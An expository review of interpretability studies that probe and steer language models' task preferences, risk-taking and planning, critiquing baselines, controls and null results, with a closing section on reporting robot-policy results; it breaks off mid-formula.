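In the research post *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, Oscar Gilg measured which tasks Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, prefers. He took 10,000 prompts from five sources: real user requests, general instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests, and prompts that set values against each other. Gilg showed Gemma two tasks at a time, and it chose one and began to complete it. Each task appeared in about 15 comparisons. Gemma strongly preferred mathematics and fiction and avoided harmful requests. Gilg computed a utility for each task from these choices, and the utilities from three repeat runs correlated at 0.94 with the original ones.

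The probe was a ridge regression on the hidden state halfway through the network, at the marker that opens the model's turn. The prompt contained only one task and didn't mention a choice. On new tasks with separately measured utilities, the probe's predictions correlated with utility at 0.86 and ranked 77% of pairs correctly. The ceiling for ranking accuracy was about 87%, because the utilities themselves don't fit the choices perfectly.

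To check whether the probe had only learned which topics Gemma likes, Gilg trained it on 11 topics and tested it on the twelfth. He did the same with two other networks:

| Input to the probe | Correlation with utility on unseen topics |
|---|---|
| Gemma after training as an assistant | 0.82 |
| Gemma before that training (the base model) | 0.63 |
| Small text encoder | 0.35 |

A reader objected that the encoder, with 22 million parameters, was too weak a baseline. Gilg agreed, tried one with 8 billion, and found that it did almost as well as the base model. So a good description of the task contains a large part of the signal. The rest could come from Gemma's evaluation, but Gilg accepted that it could instead come from assistant training teaching the model to gather information at the marker where he placed the probe.

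*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) uses the larger encoder as its standard baseline. The paper's probes outperformed this baseline on both Gemma and Qwen-3.5-122B, and the margin was larger on unseen topics than on familiar ones.

### Why unseen topics are not enough

A preference probe can use a task's content as a shortcut. The task's topic, difficulty or harmfulness affects whether the model picks it, and all three are easy to decode from the hidden state.

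A made-up example shows how far one such property can go. Suppose half of the tasks are harmless, with an average utility of 1, and half are harmful, with an average of −1. Within each half, utility varies with a standard deviation of 0.5. A probe that detects only harmfulness has a correlation with utility of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{1 + 0.25}} \approx 0.89$$

The probe also ranks about 75% of pairs correctly, because it gets nearly every mixed pair right and ties on the others. These figures are close to Gilg's, although the probe can't predict which of two harmless tasks the model prefers.

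Testing a probe on held-out topics rules out only topic-specific cues. The probe can still learn to detect harmfulness from requests about hacking and apply it to requests about fraud. It can likewise learn cues for a task's difficulty or the length of the answer it calls for, which also carry over between topics.

### Changing the preference and keeping the task

A stricter test keeps the task the same and changes what the model prefers. A score that depends only on the task's text can't change in this test. Gilg did this by placing instructions such as "You hate cheese" before the task. He used one positive and one negative instruction for each of eight subjects. For tasks about the instruction's subject, changes in the probe's score correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often Gemma chose the task.

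He also made the instructions conflict with the type of task, for example by telling Gemma that it loves cheese and finds mathematics tedious, then offering a mathematics problem about cheese. The correlation was 0.88. In the most fine-grained test, two ten-sentence biographies differed in one sentence, which expressed either an interest or a dislike. The task matching that sentence had the largest difference in score of 50 tasks in 36 of 40 comparisons, and the second largest in the other four.

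Gilg then measured complete sets of utilities under the new instructions. They had a correlation of only 0.11 with the original utilities, yet the original probe predicted them at 0.63. Beating 0.11 doesn't by itself rule out a fixed score, because such a score might happen to reflect the part of the original preferences that survived. But there is a limit to how well it could do. If a fixed score $p$ has correlation $r_{pu}$ with the old utilities, and these have correlation $r_{uv}$ with the new ones, then

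$$r_{pv} \le r_{pu}\,r_{uv} + \sqrt{(1 - r_{pu}^2)(1 - r_{uv}^2)}$$

The last column below applies this limit, assuming the probe fits the old utilities on these tasks as well as it did in the main test.

| Source of the new preferences | Old and new utilities | Probe and new utilities | Limit for a fixed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated likes and dislikes | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| "Evil" persona | −0.15 | 0.24 | 0.37 |

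The result in the first row is just above the limit. A score that depended only on the task could not come near that limit for both an instruction about cheese and its opposite, so the probe's score must also depend on the instruction.

The second row comes from Gilg and colleagues, who told Gemma to play a character who enjoys cruelty. They treat a result above −0.15 as evidence that the two personas share a representation of preference, but a score that doesn't change with the persona could also have produced their 0.24. Correlating the evil persona's utilities with probe scores computed *without* the persona prompt would show whether it did. The result is also fragile, since Gilg's post reported −0.16 for the probe with the same character but a different set of tasks and a slightly different layer and position.

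### A probe that detects the instruction

These tests don't rule out another shortcut, because the instruction is part of the input. A probe could detect that the prompt praises cheese and that the task is about cheese, and combine the two. Its output would then reflect the content of the whole prompt rather than the model's evaluation of the task.

Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on the larger text encoder to predict Gemma's utilities, then tested it on true and false statements. An instruction to lie reversed the probe's ranking of the two, even though the encoder was not choosing anything. The researchers report encoder results for truth, politics and harm, but not for the biographies, where the output of an encoder given the whole prompt could also reflect the changed sentence.

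For harm, the evil persona reversed the result on Gemma's probe but not on the encoder's. Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with harmless rewrites and added a reply that complied with each request. With no persona, the harmful versions scored 4.52 lower on Gemma's probe and 3.23 lower on the encoder's. With the evil persona, they scored 1.15 higher on Gemma's probe but still 1.01 lower on the encoder's.

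This reversal is the best evidence that the probe detects something a good description of the text lacks, but it appeared only at the end of Gemma's reply. The gap shrank towards zero without changing sign at the end of the user's request and at both positions in Qwen. A harmful reply also fits an evil character, so the probe might detect how well the text follows the persona prompt.

Gilg and colleagues offer several arguments against that explanation. They trained the probe without any persona prompt. The conflicting instructions include no rule for weighing cheese against mathematics, yet the probe's score still follows Gemma's choices. When they steered Gemma towards a harmless task under the evil persona, it chose that task, whereas steering it towards obeying the persona should have favoured the harmful one. They accept that there may be other explanations involving instructions or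 how much a task stands out in the prompt.

Fine-tuning can change preferences without any instruction, which avoids the problem. The results so far are mixed. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe from the original model predicted the preferences of all eleven fine-tuned characters better than the original model's utilities did, but those utilities are a weak baseline, as they were for the evil persona. In Qwen-3.5-122B, a probe from the original model had a correlation of −0.10 with the preferences of a version fine-tuned to be sadistic.

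### Labels made from the model's own choices

The utilities summarise Gemma's choices, so a probe that predicts the utilities may be detecting the upcoming choice rather than an evaluation that leads to it. A model that followed a fixed rule, such as always choosing the mathematics problem when there is one, would also have utilities, much as a simulated animal that had only a policy appeared to have action values.

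A reader of the post raised a similar objection, that the probe might detect what is likely to appear in the answer, and suggested testing it on an arbitrary choice between two statements about Abraham Lincoln. Gilg replied that the probe's input is a single task with no choice in the prompt, so it cannot compare two options.

The reply rules out the simplest form of circularity, in which the hidden state contains the decision "Task A". This is a risk in prompts with two tasks. When Gilg and colleagues replaced the hidden state at the end of the user's turn with the one from a run with the tasks in the opposite order, Gemma switched its choice in 57% of cases. A probe trained at that position on paired prompts could therefore have been decoding only the decision.

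But every single-task prompt is a request, and just before replying the model may already be set to comply or refuse. A model that tends to refuse a task will rarely choose it, so the hidden state could predict utility because it encodes whether the model will comply. Gilg and colleagues' test with true and false statements doesn't rule this out either. The probe scored true statements clearly higher than false ones, which they count as generalisation to another kind of preference, but a truthful assistant is also more likely to say true statements.

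To test whether a probe detects how much the model likes a task or which task it is about to choose, one could tell the model to pick whichever task has the longer prompt. A signal for the coming choice should then favour long prompts, while a signal for liking should not change. This test still needs a definition of liking that doesn't depend on choice. The Thurstonian measure infers preferences from choices, so a model following the instruction would appear to prefer long prompts.

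Researchers can also test whether the utilities predict behaviour other than choosing. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utilities predicted more than 85% of held-out choices for every model and type of outcome. The experimenters then gave models pairs of identical tasks, promising a high-utility outcome for success on one and a low-utility outcome for success on the other. Judges compared the work without knowing which outcome had been promised. The promise of a high-utility outcome did not reliably lead to better work. A utility score can therefore predict choices well without measuring something the model will work for.

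### Steering the choice

In the post, Gilg added the probe's direction to the hidden states at one task's words and subtracted it from those at the other's. He used 300 pairs of tasks on which Gemma's choice varied. The best strength, 3% of the hidden state's usual length, changed the probability of choosing a task by about 17 percentage points, while random directions had almost no effect. At strengths above 5%, Gemma's output became incoherent.

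Other interventions had mixed results. Steering at the start of Gemma's reply changed how it rated a task in two of three rating formats, but steering at the task's words didn't. In a small sample, steering had no strong effect on answers to questions such as "how do you feel?" Gilg called the causal evidence weak.

The later paper reports a far larger effect. Steering at layer 23 raised the probability of choosing the favoured task from about 0.01 to about 0.99. The earlier experiment used a direction from layer 31, outside the layers where steering worked best, which may explain much of the difference. Gilg and colleagues extended the range of steering strengths after seeing the results, but an effect this large doesn't depend on that decision.

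Two further results complicate the picture:

- In Qwen, the probe predicted utility even better than in Gemma (0.95 against 0.87), but steering moved choices by only 0.06. This was a pilot with ten pairs, so it rules out an effect as large as Gemma's but not a modest one.
- Removing the direction from Gemma's hidden states left 98% to 99% of its choices unchanged, even at layer 23.

Gemma's choices therefore respond to the direction but don't depend on it alone. Gilg and colleagues suggest that other directions carry enough of the same information. But in their control, removing a random direction changed between 4% and 25% of choices, which is puzzling because a random direction in a 5,376-dimensional space should normally contain very little of the hidden state. The removal result is hard to interpret until someone explains this.

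Even the large effect in Gemma doesn't show that the direction represents liking, because adding a signal for "this task will be the subject of the reply" to a task's words would also make Gemma choose that task.

### Whether anything matters to the model

Gilg undertook the study because language models might have welfare. On many philosophical accounts, a desire is an internal evaluation that drives behaviour, and pleasure and pain also involve evaluations. On these accounts, a lack of such evaluations would count against a model having desires or feelings, while finding them would satisfy one of several conditions. Gilg and colleagues state that their experiments don't test for consciousness or welfare, and they don't claim that language models can have experiences that feel good or bad.

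The base model results make it harder to infer desires from a probe. The base model's hidden states predict the assistant's preferences with a score of 0.63 on unseen topics, but few people think that a network trained only to continue text wants anything. Gilg suggests two explanations. The base model may learn to represent what any character it is writing would value, in which case any desires would belong to the character. Or it may learn complex descriptions that happen to correlate with preferences, which assistant training may later turn into evaluations.

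Comparing several measures of preference gives a partial check on what a model's choices mean. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) compared what models said they preferred with what they did when exploring a virtual environment and choosing topics of conversation. The two often agreed, but less so in some models and conditions, and changing the set-up altered the responses. Tagliabue and Dung remain uncertain whether they measured welfare.

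*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) reviews a study of "functional pleasure and pain" in language models. Across 42 models, the correlation between models' reports about their own state and their choices between past experiences averaged 0.47, so the two measures share about a fifth of their variance. Even perfect agreement would not settle whether models feel anything, because a model trained on human writing could learn to report and choose consistently without feeling.

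## Two null results and what each rules out

Most of the studies so far found a signal but had trouble showing what it was. Two papers from 2026 report null results instead. In one, changing a model's hidden states produced no reliable change in how much it bet. In the other, a probe for identifying part of the option that a model was about to reject did worse than a baseline with no access to the hidden states. Neither result shows that the model lacks the signal, because both methods also did poorly on tests that should have been easier.

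### Realised losses and paper losses

A gambler who has lost 100 francs and is still at the table has a paper loss. The loss is realised once the gambler settles up and leaves. Imas (2016), in *The Realization Effect*, found that people take more risk after a paper loss and less after a realised one. However, *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes* (2019) reports little difference in risk-taking after the two kinds of loss when the gambles are negatively skewed, meaning the rare outcome is a large loss.

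Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, asked whether language models represent this distinction and use it when they bet. Whether a loss is realised isn't itself a value, but it affects how people value a risky bet, so the same tests apply. They first gave 25 models short scenarios and asked for a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs (CHF) and a risk rating from 1 to 5. The models reacted to the framing, but not as people do. They wagered more after large realised losses than after small ones, whereas the human pattern is to wager less.

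They then looked inside Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. They wrote pairs of prompts that described an outcome once as still open and once as closed, and used 756 of these pairs to compute a mean difference at layer 18:

$$v = \mu_{\text{realised}} - \mu_{\text{paper}}$$

A pair counts as correct if the realised version projects higher on $v$ than the paper version.

| Prompts | Pairs | Correct | Average difference in projection |
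|---|---|---|---|
| Used to compute the direction | 756 | 89.2% | 417 |
| Held-out validation | 756 | 91.1% | 413 |
| New pairs written by another model, DeepSeek | 28 | 92.9% | 444 |
| Pairs that ask for a wager | 324 | 80.6% | 137 |
| New wager pairs written by DeepSeek | 12 | 75.0% | 123 |

The distinction is clearly decodable, but it is weaker in the prompts that ask for a wager, which Walsh and Barkett used for steering. The two versions of a pair have to differ in wording, and without a text-only baseline we can't tell how much of the accuracy comes from words such as "closed". Walsh and Barkett accept that the direction may track a broad contrast between open and closed situations.

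### From 84 francs to 5

Across all the wager prompts, wagers were 84.44 CHF higher for each standard deviation increase in the projection ($p < 10^{-5}$). This could mean that the model uses the signal, or it could come from other differences between the prompts, such as the amount of money, whether the outcome was a gain or a loss, and whether the scenario was a casino or an investment. If casino prompts happened to have both higher projections and higher wagers, the two would correlate even if Gemma ignored realised status.

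When Walsh and Barkett controlled for these features, the figure fell to 5.21 CHF ($p = 0.776$). But the estimated link with the risk rating hardly changed, going from 0.136 points per standard deviation before the controls ($p = 0.021$) to 0.134 after them ($p = 0.053$).

One of the controls was whether the prompt was the realised or the paper version, which removes the main difference the direction is meant to detect. The test therefore covers only whether Gemma bets differently when the signal is unusually strong for a prompt of its kind.

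The comparison within pairs has the same limitation. Walsh and Barkett took the difference in projection between the two versions of each pair and correlated it with the differences in wager and risk rating. The correlation was 0.072 for the wager and 0.001 for the risk rating. If all 324 pairs produced valid answers, the 95% interval for the wager correlation runs from about −0.04 to 0.18, so a strong relationship is unlikely.

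But a model could use realised status and still show no correlation here. If Gemma bet exactly 50 CHF less in every realised version, realised status would account for the whole difference in every pair, but that difference would never vary, so it couldn't correlate with the strength of the signal. The direct test is the average difference in wager between the two versions, which Walsh and Barkett don't report.

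That average also affects how to interpret the steering experiment. If Gemma bets the same after realised and paper losses, then an edit that perfectly switched one into the other should not change the wager, so the null result wouldn't show whether the edit worked.

### Steering between −50 and +150

Walsh and Barkett scaled $v$ to length 1, multiplied it by a chosen strength and added the result to the last token's hidden state at layer 18 on all 648 wager prompts. Positive strengths push towards "realised" and negative ones towards "paper". The model gave usable answers both with and without steering on between 473 and 483 of the prompts.

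| Strength | Mean change in wager (CHF) | Mean change in risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.80 | +0.094 |
| +50 | +7.24 | +0.013 |
| +75 | +8.21 | −0.025 |
| +100 | +15.24 | −0.050 |
| +150 | +12.80 | −0.080 |

The median change was zero in every case. Wagers rose slightly whichever way the edit pushed, which a general disturbance to the model might explain. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show whether any edit of that size raises wagers this much, but Walsh and Barkett report no such control.

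Walsh and Barkett call the lack of a reversal the clearest evidence that the direction doesn't control risk-taking. This is right for the wagers, but the mean risk rating does change sign, falling almost steadily from +0.094 at −50 to −0.080 at +150. The zero medians don't rule out a small effect of this kind, because the median change would still be zero if steering lowered the rating by one point on 45% of prompts and left the rest alone. The drift may be noise, since it covers less than a fifth of a point on a five-point scale, but Walsh and Barkett acknowledge that they give no uncertainty intervals for it.

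Many answers also broke the required format of exactly two whole numbers, including 222 of the 648 at a strength of −50. Among the answers at that strength that kept to the format, the wager still rose by 7.22 CHF.

It is also unclear how large the edits were compared with natural differences, because that depends on whether the projections in the first table use the original vector $v$ or $v$ scaled to length 1.

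- If they use the version with length 1, the natural difference in the wager prompts is 137. An edit of 50 is then about a third of the natural difference, and an edit of 150 slightly exceeds it.
- If they use the original vector, the average difference on the training pairs equals the squared length of $v$. The length is then $\sqrt{417} \approx 20.4$, and the natural difference in the wager prompts is $137/20.4 \approx 6.7$. The edits would be between 7 and 22 times that size.

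Some of the edits in one case may have been too weak to matter, while all of the edits in the other pushed Gemma far outside its normal range. Walsh and Barkett argue that weakness can't explain the result, because even a weak edit should produce a reversal between positive and negative strengths. But that reversal would be small, and a general rise of about 10 CHF could easily hide it.

### A positive control that barely moved

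To check whether the direction could affect anything, Walsh and Barkett asked Gemma to classify the same 648 scenarios as "realised" or "paper". If it could, steering towards "realised" should make Gemma give that answer more often.

| Strength | Share of "realised" answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 0.120 | 0.512 |
| 0 | 0.140 | 0.520 |
| +100 | 0.198 | 0.515 |

The share moved slightly in the right direction both times. The push towards "realised" changed the total by about 38 answers out of 648. Half the scenarios were realised, so about 260 more answers could have changed from "paper" to the correct answer.

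The control also differed from the main experiment in that it used a direction computed from all the pairs, including the ones it was tested on, and an error duplicated the instructions in some prompts. The duplicated instructions may have weakened the effect, but the choice of direction should, if anything, have strengthened it.

A positive control should be an effect the researcher already knows exists, as in Gardner and colleagues' experiment on rats. Here nobody knew beforehand whether Gemma could do the classification task. Without steering, its accuracy was 52%, because it answered "paper" to nearly everything.

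If an edit hardly changes Gemma's answer to "is this loss realised?", we shouldn't expect it to change a bet that depends on that answer. The null result therefore limits how large this edit's effect on betting could be, but it is weak evidence about whether Gemma uses realised status when it bets. Walsh and Barkett favour the explanation that the direction tracks the meaning of the scenario but doesn't affect which number Gemma chooses. However, the control failed, so the edit may not have changed the meaning either. They restrict their conclusion to this model, layer and type of steering.

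### Edits that do change risk-taking

Steering often fails. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier evidence that steering vectors often have a negligible or even reversed effect on individual prompts, and that some behaviours don't respond at all. But experiments on related models have changed risky choices by steering along other directions.

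Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, compared three directions in Gemma-2-9B. The first, built from the difference between words such as "danger" and words such as "safety", hardly changed the model's choices between gambles. The other two, fitted to predict the model's own evaluations of gambles, made it more or less willing to take risks, depending on the sign. A researcher who had tried only the word-based direction would therefore have reported a null result. However, the test used only four gambles, and the fitted directions worked best near the model's output, where an edit may act on the answer more than on the evaluation behind it.

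The null result for the smaller Gemma-2-2B is misleading for another reason. The model chose the risky option 100% of the time without steering, and none of the three directions made a noticeable difference. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect. Steering towards risk could not raise the rate any further, and steering towards safety would have had to overcome an extreme preference.

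Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had models play a slot machine that loses money on average. They subtracted the average hidden state in low-bet rounds from the average in high-bet rounds. Adding the resulting direction changed bet sizes in both Gemma-2-9B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, more clearly in Gemma. A separate readout predicted risky betting, but steering with it had no such effect.

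This method would give Walsh and Barkett a much better positive control. They could build a high-bet direction in Gemma 3 4B and add it at the same layer, token and strengths, on the same prompts. If this changed the wagers, the realised direction's failure to do so would be informative; otherwise, the problem would lie in the set-up as a whole.

Trying several directions matters even when one of them separates the data best. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B responds when a developer's instruction conflicts with a user's, for example when one asks for a structured data format and the other for plain prose. Without steering, the model followed the developer in 13.2% of its coherent answers across four conflicts. Steering with the direction that best separated the data raised this to only 15.6%, while steering with the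 average of four probes, one for each type of conflict, raised it to 53.0%. None of the four probes came close to that alone. Balp-Straffon and colleagues also had to discard broken text, because at one setting the raw compliance figure doubled while 98.3% of the answers were repetitive loops.

A null result is more informative when it comes with a limit on the size of the effect that the experiment could have missed. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), small steering doses produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials in which the context normally led the model to answer falsely. If steering worked with probability $p$ on each trial, the chance of no successes would be $(1-p)^{1000}$. This falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds 0.3%, so an effect larger than that is unlikely. The paper adds that the model never answered truthfully in these trials without steering either, so the experiment could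 detect only an increase in truthful answers. Walsh and Barkett's averages and medians don't provide a limit on the size of the effect that could have been missed.

### The path the model doesn't take

A model that chooses between two actions by comparing their values needs some estimate of the value of the action it rejects. Sion looked for information about the rejected action in Gemma-4-31B-it, a much larger model from the same family.

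The task is a puzzle with two opening moves, A and B. Each leads into its own branch, a chain of arbitrarily named states that ends in a reward. The prompt lists the rules for moving between states and the reward at the end of each branch, and the model replies with A or B. The experiment tests whether a probe can use the model's hidden state from just before the reply to identify a puzzle state on the branch that the model is about to reject.

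A correct reply doesn't require any such information. The model could find the largest reward, trace the rules backwards to A or B, and ignore the other branch.

Sion planned to decode the final state of the rejected branch. A check before any activations were recorded showed that this state had the lowest reward in the prompt in all 300 pilot puzzles, so a program could find it by looking for the smallest number. Sion replaced this target with the second state on the rejected branch, in puzzles where each branch has four steps. The probe had to pick this state out of six candidates.

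To make lucky guesses less likely, Sion tested the probe on pairs of puzzles. The second puzzle in each pair changes the rejected branch but keeps the same best move, and a pair counts as correct only if the probe is right on both puzzles. Random guessing would succeed on $1/36$ of the pairs, or about 2.8%.

### Screening for competence

A model that guesses between A and B may never have worked out either branch, so a failure to decode the rejected branch would be unsurprising. Sion therefore probed only models that had first shown they could solve short puzzles.

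| Model | Correct on two-step puzzles |
|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 100% |

Guessing gives 50%, and the first model, Qwen3-4B, had to reach 70%. It failed, so Sion stopped the experiment on that model and screened the three larger ones. Only Gemma passed. On a new set of puzzles, Gemma then solved all 60 with two steps and 48 of the 60 with four.

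Gemma 3 4B would probably have failed a screen of this kind in the betting study. It was close to chance at classifying losses as realised or paper, and there was no evidence that the difference changed its bets.

Sion analysed only puzzles in which Gemma chose the better move, so the results don't cover its mistakes, where information about the other branch may matter most.

### One attempt on a sealed test set

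Sion wrote down the analysis in advance and developed the probe on one set of 4,800 puzzles. Another 4,800, with different structures and different state names, stayed sealed until the probe was final, and Sion could evaluate the probe on them only once.

The plan allowed three verdicts. The verdict would be "insufficient" if fewer than 180 pairs qualified or if they came from fewer than 100 families of related puzzles, so a shortage of data would not have counted as a failure of the hypothesis. With enough data, the verdict would be "met" if the probe beat all four baselines, with the lower end of the 95% interval for the difference above zero each time, and "not met" otherwise.

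293 pairs from 200 families qualified, which was enough data. The probe was right on about 6 of the pairs (2.0%).

| Baseline | Its score | Probe minus baseline | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the prompt's word vectors | 0.000 | +0.020 | 0.007 to 0.038 |
| Same probe trained on shuffled targets | 0.020 | 0.000 | −0.021 to 0.020 |
| Seven features of the text, plus the model's reply | 0.195 | −0.174 | −0.220 to −0.129 |
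| Probes that locate four other states and guess between the remaining two | 0.020 | +0.001 | −0.016 to 0.020 |

The verdict was "not met". The third baseline used no hidden states and didn't trace any path, yet it was right nearly ten times as often as the probe. Without this baseline, a modest success by the probe could have looked like evidence about Gemma, even though simple cues in the prompt would have done as well.

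The score on the development data had already been 0.030, so the failure was no surprise. Sion kept to the plan anyway and didn't adjust the probe.

### What the probe couldn't read

A later check on the development data showed that the probe would have failed whatever Gemma represented. It gave each candidate $c$ the score

$$s(c \mid z) = z^\top U V^\top e(c)$$

where $z$ is the hidden state before the reply, $e(c)$ is a fixed vector for the candidate's name, and training sets the matrices $U$ and $V$. The names were arbitrary, and $e(c)$ was the same whatever role the state played in the puzzle. The probe therefore had to find the name itself in $z$, including names it had never met in training.

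It couldn't do this even for the first state on the *chosen* branch, which the prompt gives explicitly, and its accuracy there was close to chance. But simple linear probes could decode which move Gemma was about to choose with at least 97% accuracy, so the hidden states did contain usable information.

Writing the plan in advance prevented Sion from changing the analysis until it gave a positive result, but it didn't make the probe sensitive. The 0.020 reliably measures a probe that couldn't have found the target. Sion could have learned this from a test on the chosen branch before opening the sealed data.

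### Finding the rejected state by elimination

Sion then replaced the fixed vector $e(c)$ with Gemma's hidden state at the candidate's name in the prompt. This vector reflects the rules around the name. The score on pairs in the development data rose to about 0.69, which looks like strong evidence that Gemma represents the path it doesn't take.

Each puzzle has exactly two states at the second step, one on each branch, so anyone who knows both states and which one is on the chosen branch also knows which is on the rejected branch. Sion built a control that identified the chosen state and then picked the other one. It was right on 81.8% of pairs, compared with 68.8% for the probe that decoded the rejected state directly.

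No accuracy on this task could rule out that the probe worked by elimination, though this doesn't prove that it did. More puzzles wouldn't have helped, because the chosen state reveals the answer in all of them. Sion had already prepared a new confirmatory test but suspended it for this reason.

The problem can arise whenever exactly one of two options has the property of interest. A probe that identifies the better of two moves also identifies the worse one, so it needn't contain a separate estimate for each.

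### Matched puzzles with a hidden switch

The repaired design adds a fork to the rejected branch, leading to two states, P and Q. In the first puzzle of a pair, P leads to a reward and Q to a dead end, and in the second puzzle these outcomes are swapped. Gemma's choice, the chosen branch and the list of names stay the same, so the probe can no longer find the answer by eliminating the chosen state.

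In an early version, the number of times each name appeared in the prompt still revealed which state led to the reward. Sion lengthened the dead ends to remove this cue.

The order of the rules also matters. In what Sion calls late pairs, P and Q appear before the first line that differs between the two puzzles. A language model's hidden state at a word depends only on the text up to that word, so Gemma's vectors for P and Q are identical in both puzzles. A probe that used only these vectors and the model's choice would have to give the same answer for both puzzles and would be wrong on one of them, so its accuracy couldn't exceed 50%. To do better, it would need information from the hidden state just before the reply.

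The original scoring rule was also flawed. It counted a pair as a success when the probe was right on both puzzles, and assumed that guessing would achieve this 25% of the time, which is true only if the two guesses are independent. A probe that has no information about the answer but always gives opposite answers to the two puzzles is equally likely to be right on both or wrong on both, so it succeeds on 50% of pairs. In a simulation, such a probe passed under the original rule every time. Sion switched to accuracy on single puzzles, which stays at 50% for this probe, and compared whole families of puzzles in the significance test. In further simulations, the new rule gave false positives in about 2.5% of cases or fewer, as intended.

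### A result of 0.521

This time Sion included positive controls from the start. In the main one, the probe had to identify, from 12 candidates, the first state on the chosen branch with an accuracy of at least 0.80.

| What the probe had to identify | First run | Larger run |
|---|---|---|
| First state on the chosen branch (12 candidates) | 0.399 | 0.886 |
| Which state continues the chosen branch | – | 0.756 |
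| Which state continues the rejected branch, late pairs | 0.479 | 0.521 |
| Which state continues the rejected branch, early pairs | – | 0.703 |

The control failed in the first run, so Sion classed the result of 0.479 as inconclusive. For the larger run, Sion added 3,000 puzzles and chose the layer using the control rather than the target. This time the control passed, and accuracy on late pairs was 0.521 (95% interval 0.480 to 0.557), which is not distinguishable from guessing ($p = 0.18$).

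This null is more informative than the one on the sealed test set. The probe can now read some facts about the puzzle, and the interval makes an accuracy much above 0.56 unlikely for puzzles like these. It is still exploratory, because Sion never ran the repaired design on a sealed test set. (A set of 600 families would probably have missed an effect as small as the one observed.)

In the early pairs, the changed rules come before P and Q, so the vectors for P and Q can differ between the two puzzles. Accuracy rose to 0.703 on these pairs, while controls that left out the hidden state before the reply reached at most 0.517. Gemma's hidden states therefore contain some information about how the rejected branch continues. The null result is narrow because the late pairs test only whether the hidden state before the reply is enough to recover this information when the vectors for P and Q don't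 help.

The positive-control score of 0.756 for the chosen branch pools all the puzzle types, including those in which the candidates' vectors could differ, so it doesn't show that the probe can identify a continuation when the vectors are identical. The only evidence for that is an analysis Sion added afterwards, in which the probe reached 0.712 on the chosen branch with identical vectors. That analysis covers 26 families, and the interval runs from 0.596 to 0.827. The probe can probably do the task, but a planned control with as many families as the main test would have made the null result much stronger.

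### What failed detection constrains

Sion states as a general rule that a failure to detect something is a result about the instrument and the population tested, and doesn't by itself show that the thing is absent from the model. Here the instrument is one type of probe on one layer, at the last token before the reply, and the population is puzzles of a single kind that Gemma-4-31B-it solved correctly.

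The rule could become an excuse for never accepting a negative result, since there is always another probe to try. To prevent this, Sion requires that a null result from a sensitive test with enough data be able to count against a specific hypothesis. The null result on the late pairs is moderate evidence against the hypothesis that, just before replying, Gemma summarises both branches in a form this probe can decode.

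In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) found a positive result on a related question, using a different method and model. They trained small language models to find a route between two points in a graph that contained two correct routes and a decoy sharing no intermediate points with them. The researchers compressed the hidden states from before the answer into a short code and measured how much information it shared with the correct route that the model didn't use. The code shared 7.6 times as much information with that route as with the decoy when routes were short, and 1.45 times as much when they were long.

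The decoy makes elimination a much smaller concern, because knowing which route the model took still leaves two others to choose between. The ratio could reflect only a record of which points connect to the goal, but even that record would contain information about a route the model didn't take.

This result and Sion's are compatible. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained their models on the task itself and used hidden states from the whole prompt instead of the last token. Their unused route was also a correct answer that the model might have given. In Sion's puzzles, the rejected branch was always the worse one, and its details were no longer useful once Gemma had found the larger reward.

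## Reporting borderline and null results stage by stage

Zhang and colleagues were right not to merge their decoding, matching and online results into "a single headline number", but each result also needs a fair comparator, an interval and a verdict that fits the evidence. Readers can work out most of this from the published counts, which show that the "no-gain" result on the middle drawer is inconclusive.

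### What an average hides

Averaging the three stages for each task would give 0.68 for the drawer and 0.71 for the plate, although the selector's gain over random choice was five times larger on the plate. Both averages include Pi0.5's best $R^2$ of 0.74. The other two values are accuracy on matched pairs, which was 92% for the drawer and 95% for the plate, and success with the selector, which was 39% and 44%. If the robot had failed every attempt at the drawer with the selector, the drawer's average would still be 0.55.

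The average is also arbitrary because the stages have different units. Chance is 50% for pairwise accuracy, while $R^2$ has no lower limit and reached −0.853 on RobotWin. A success rate is hard to interpret without another method's rate on the same task. Rescaling any of these numbers would change the average and might change which task ranks first.

The stages also use different data and different probes. The $R^2$ comes from frames of ten tasks, the matched pairs from three tasks, and the success rates from new attempts. The $R^2$ of 0.74 comes from a probe on Pi0.5's vision encoder, but the matched-pair test and the selector used probes on later layers. Zhang and colleagues don't report the $R^2$ of the selector's probe on LIBERO-Goal, so the first-stage result for that probe is missing.

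Averaging decodability and causal effect can also give opposite findings the same middling score. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the parts of the hidden state that correspond to the objects, but replacing those parts had no effect on the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer even though a probe could recover little about the count.

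### Intervals for the robot results

The gain over random choice is the difference between two success rates, $p_1 - p_0$. If each method made $n$ independent attempts, its standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}$$

and the 95% interval is the gain plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In the three-task run, the selector succeeded in 191 of 450 attempts and random choice in 166. The gain is 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 3.3, so the interval runs from −0.8 to 11.9.

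This calculation treats the attempts as unpaired, but Zhang and colleagues paired them by task, server and episode number. Pairing usually makes a comparison more precise, because some starting positions are hard for both methods. *Biostatistics as a Tool for Medical Research* describes a study of 24 patients and 24 matched controls that lost this benefit by using an unpaired test.

For paired successes and failures, the usual choice is McNemar's test. It uses only the pairs in which one method succeeded and the other failed. If the selector alone succeeded in $b$ pairs and random choice alone in $c$, the gain is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is

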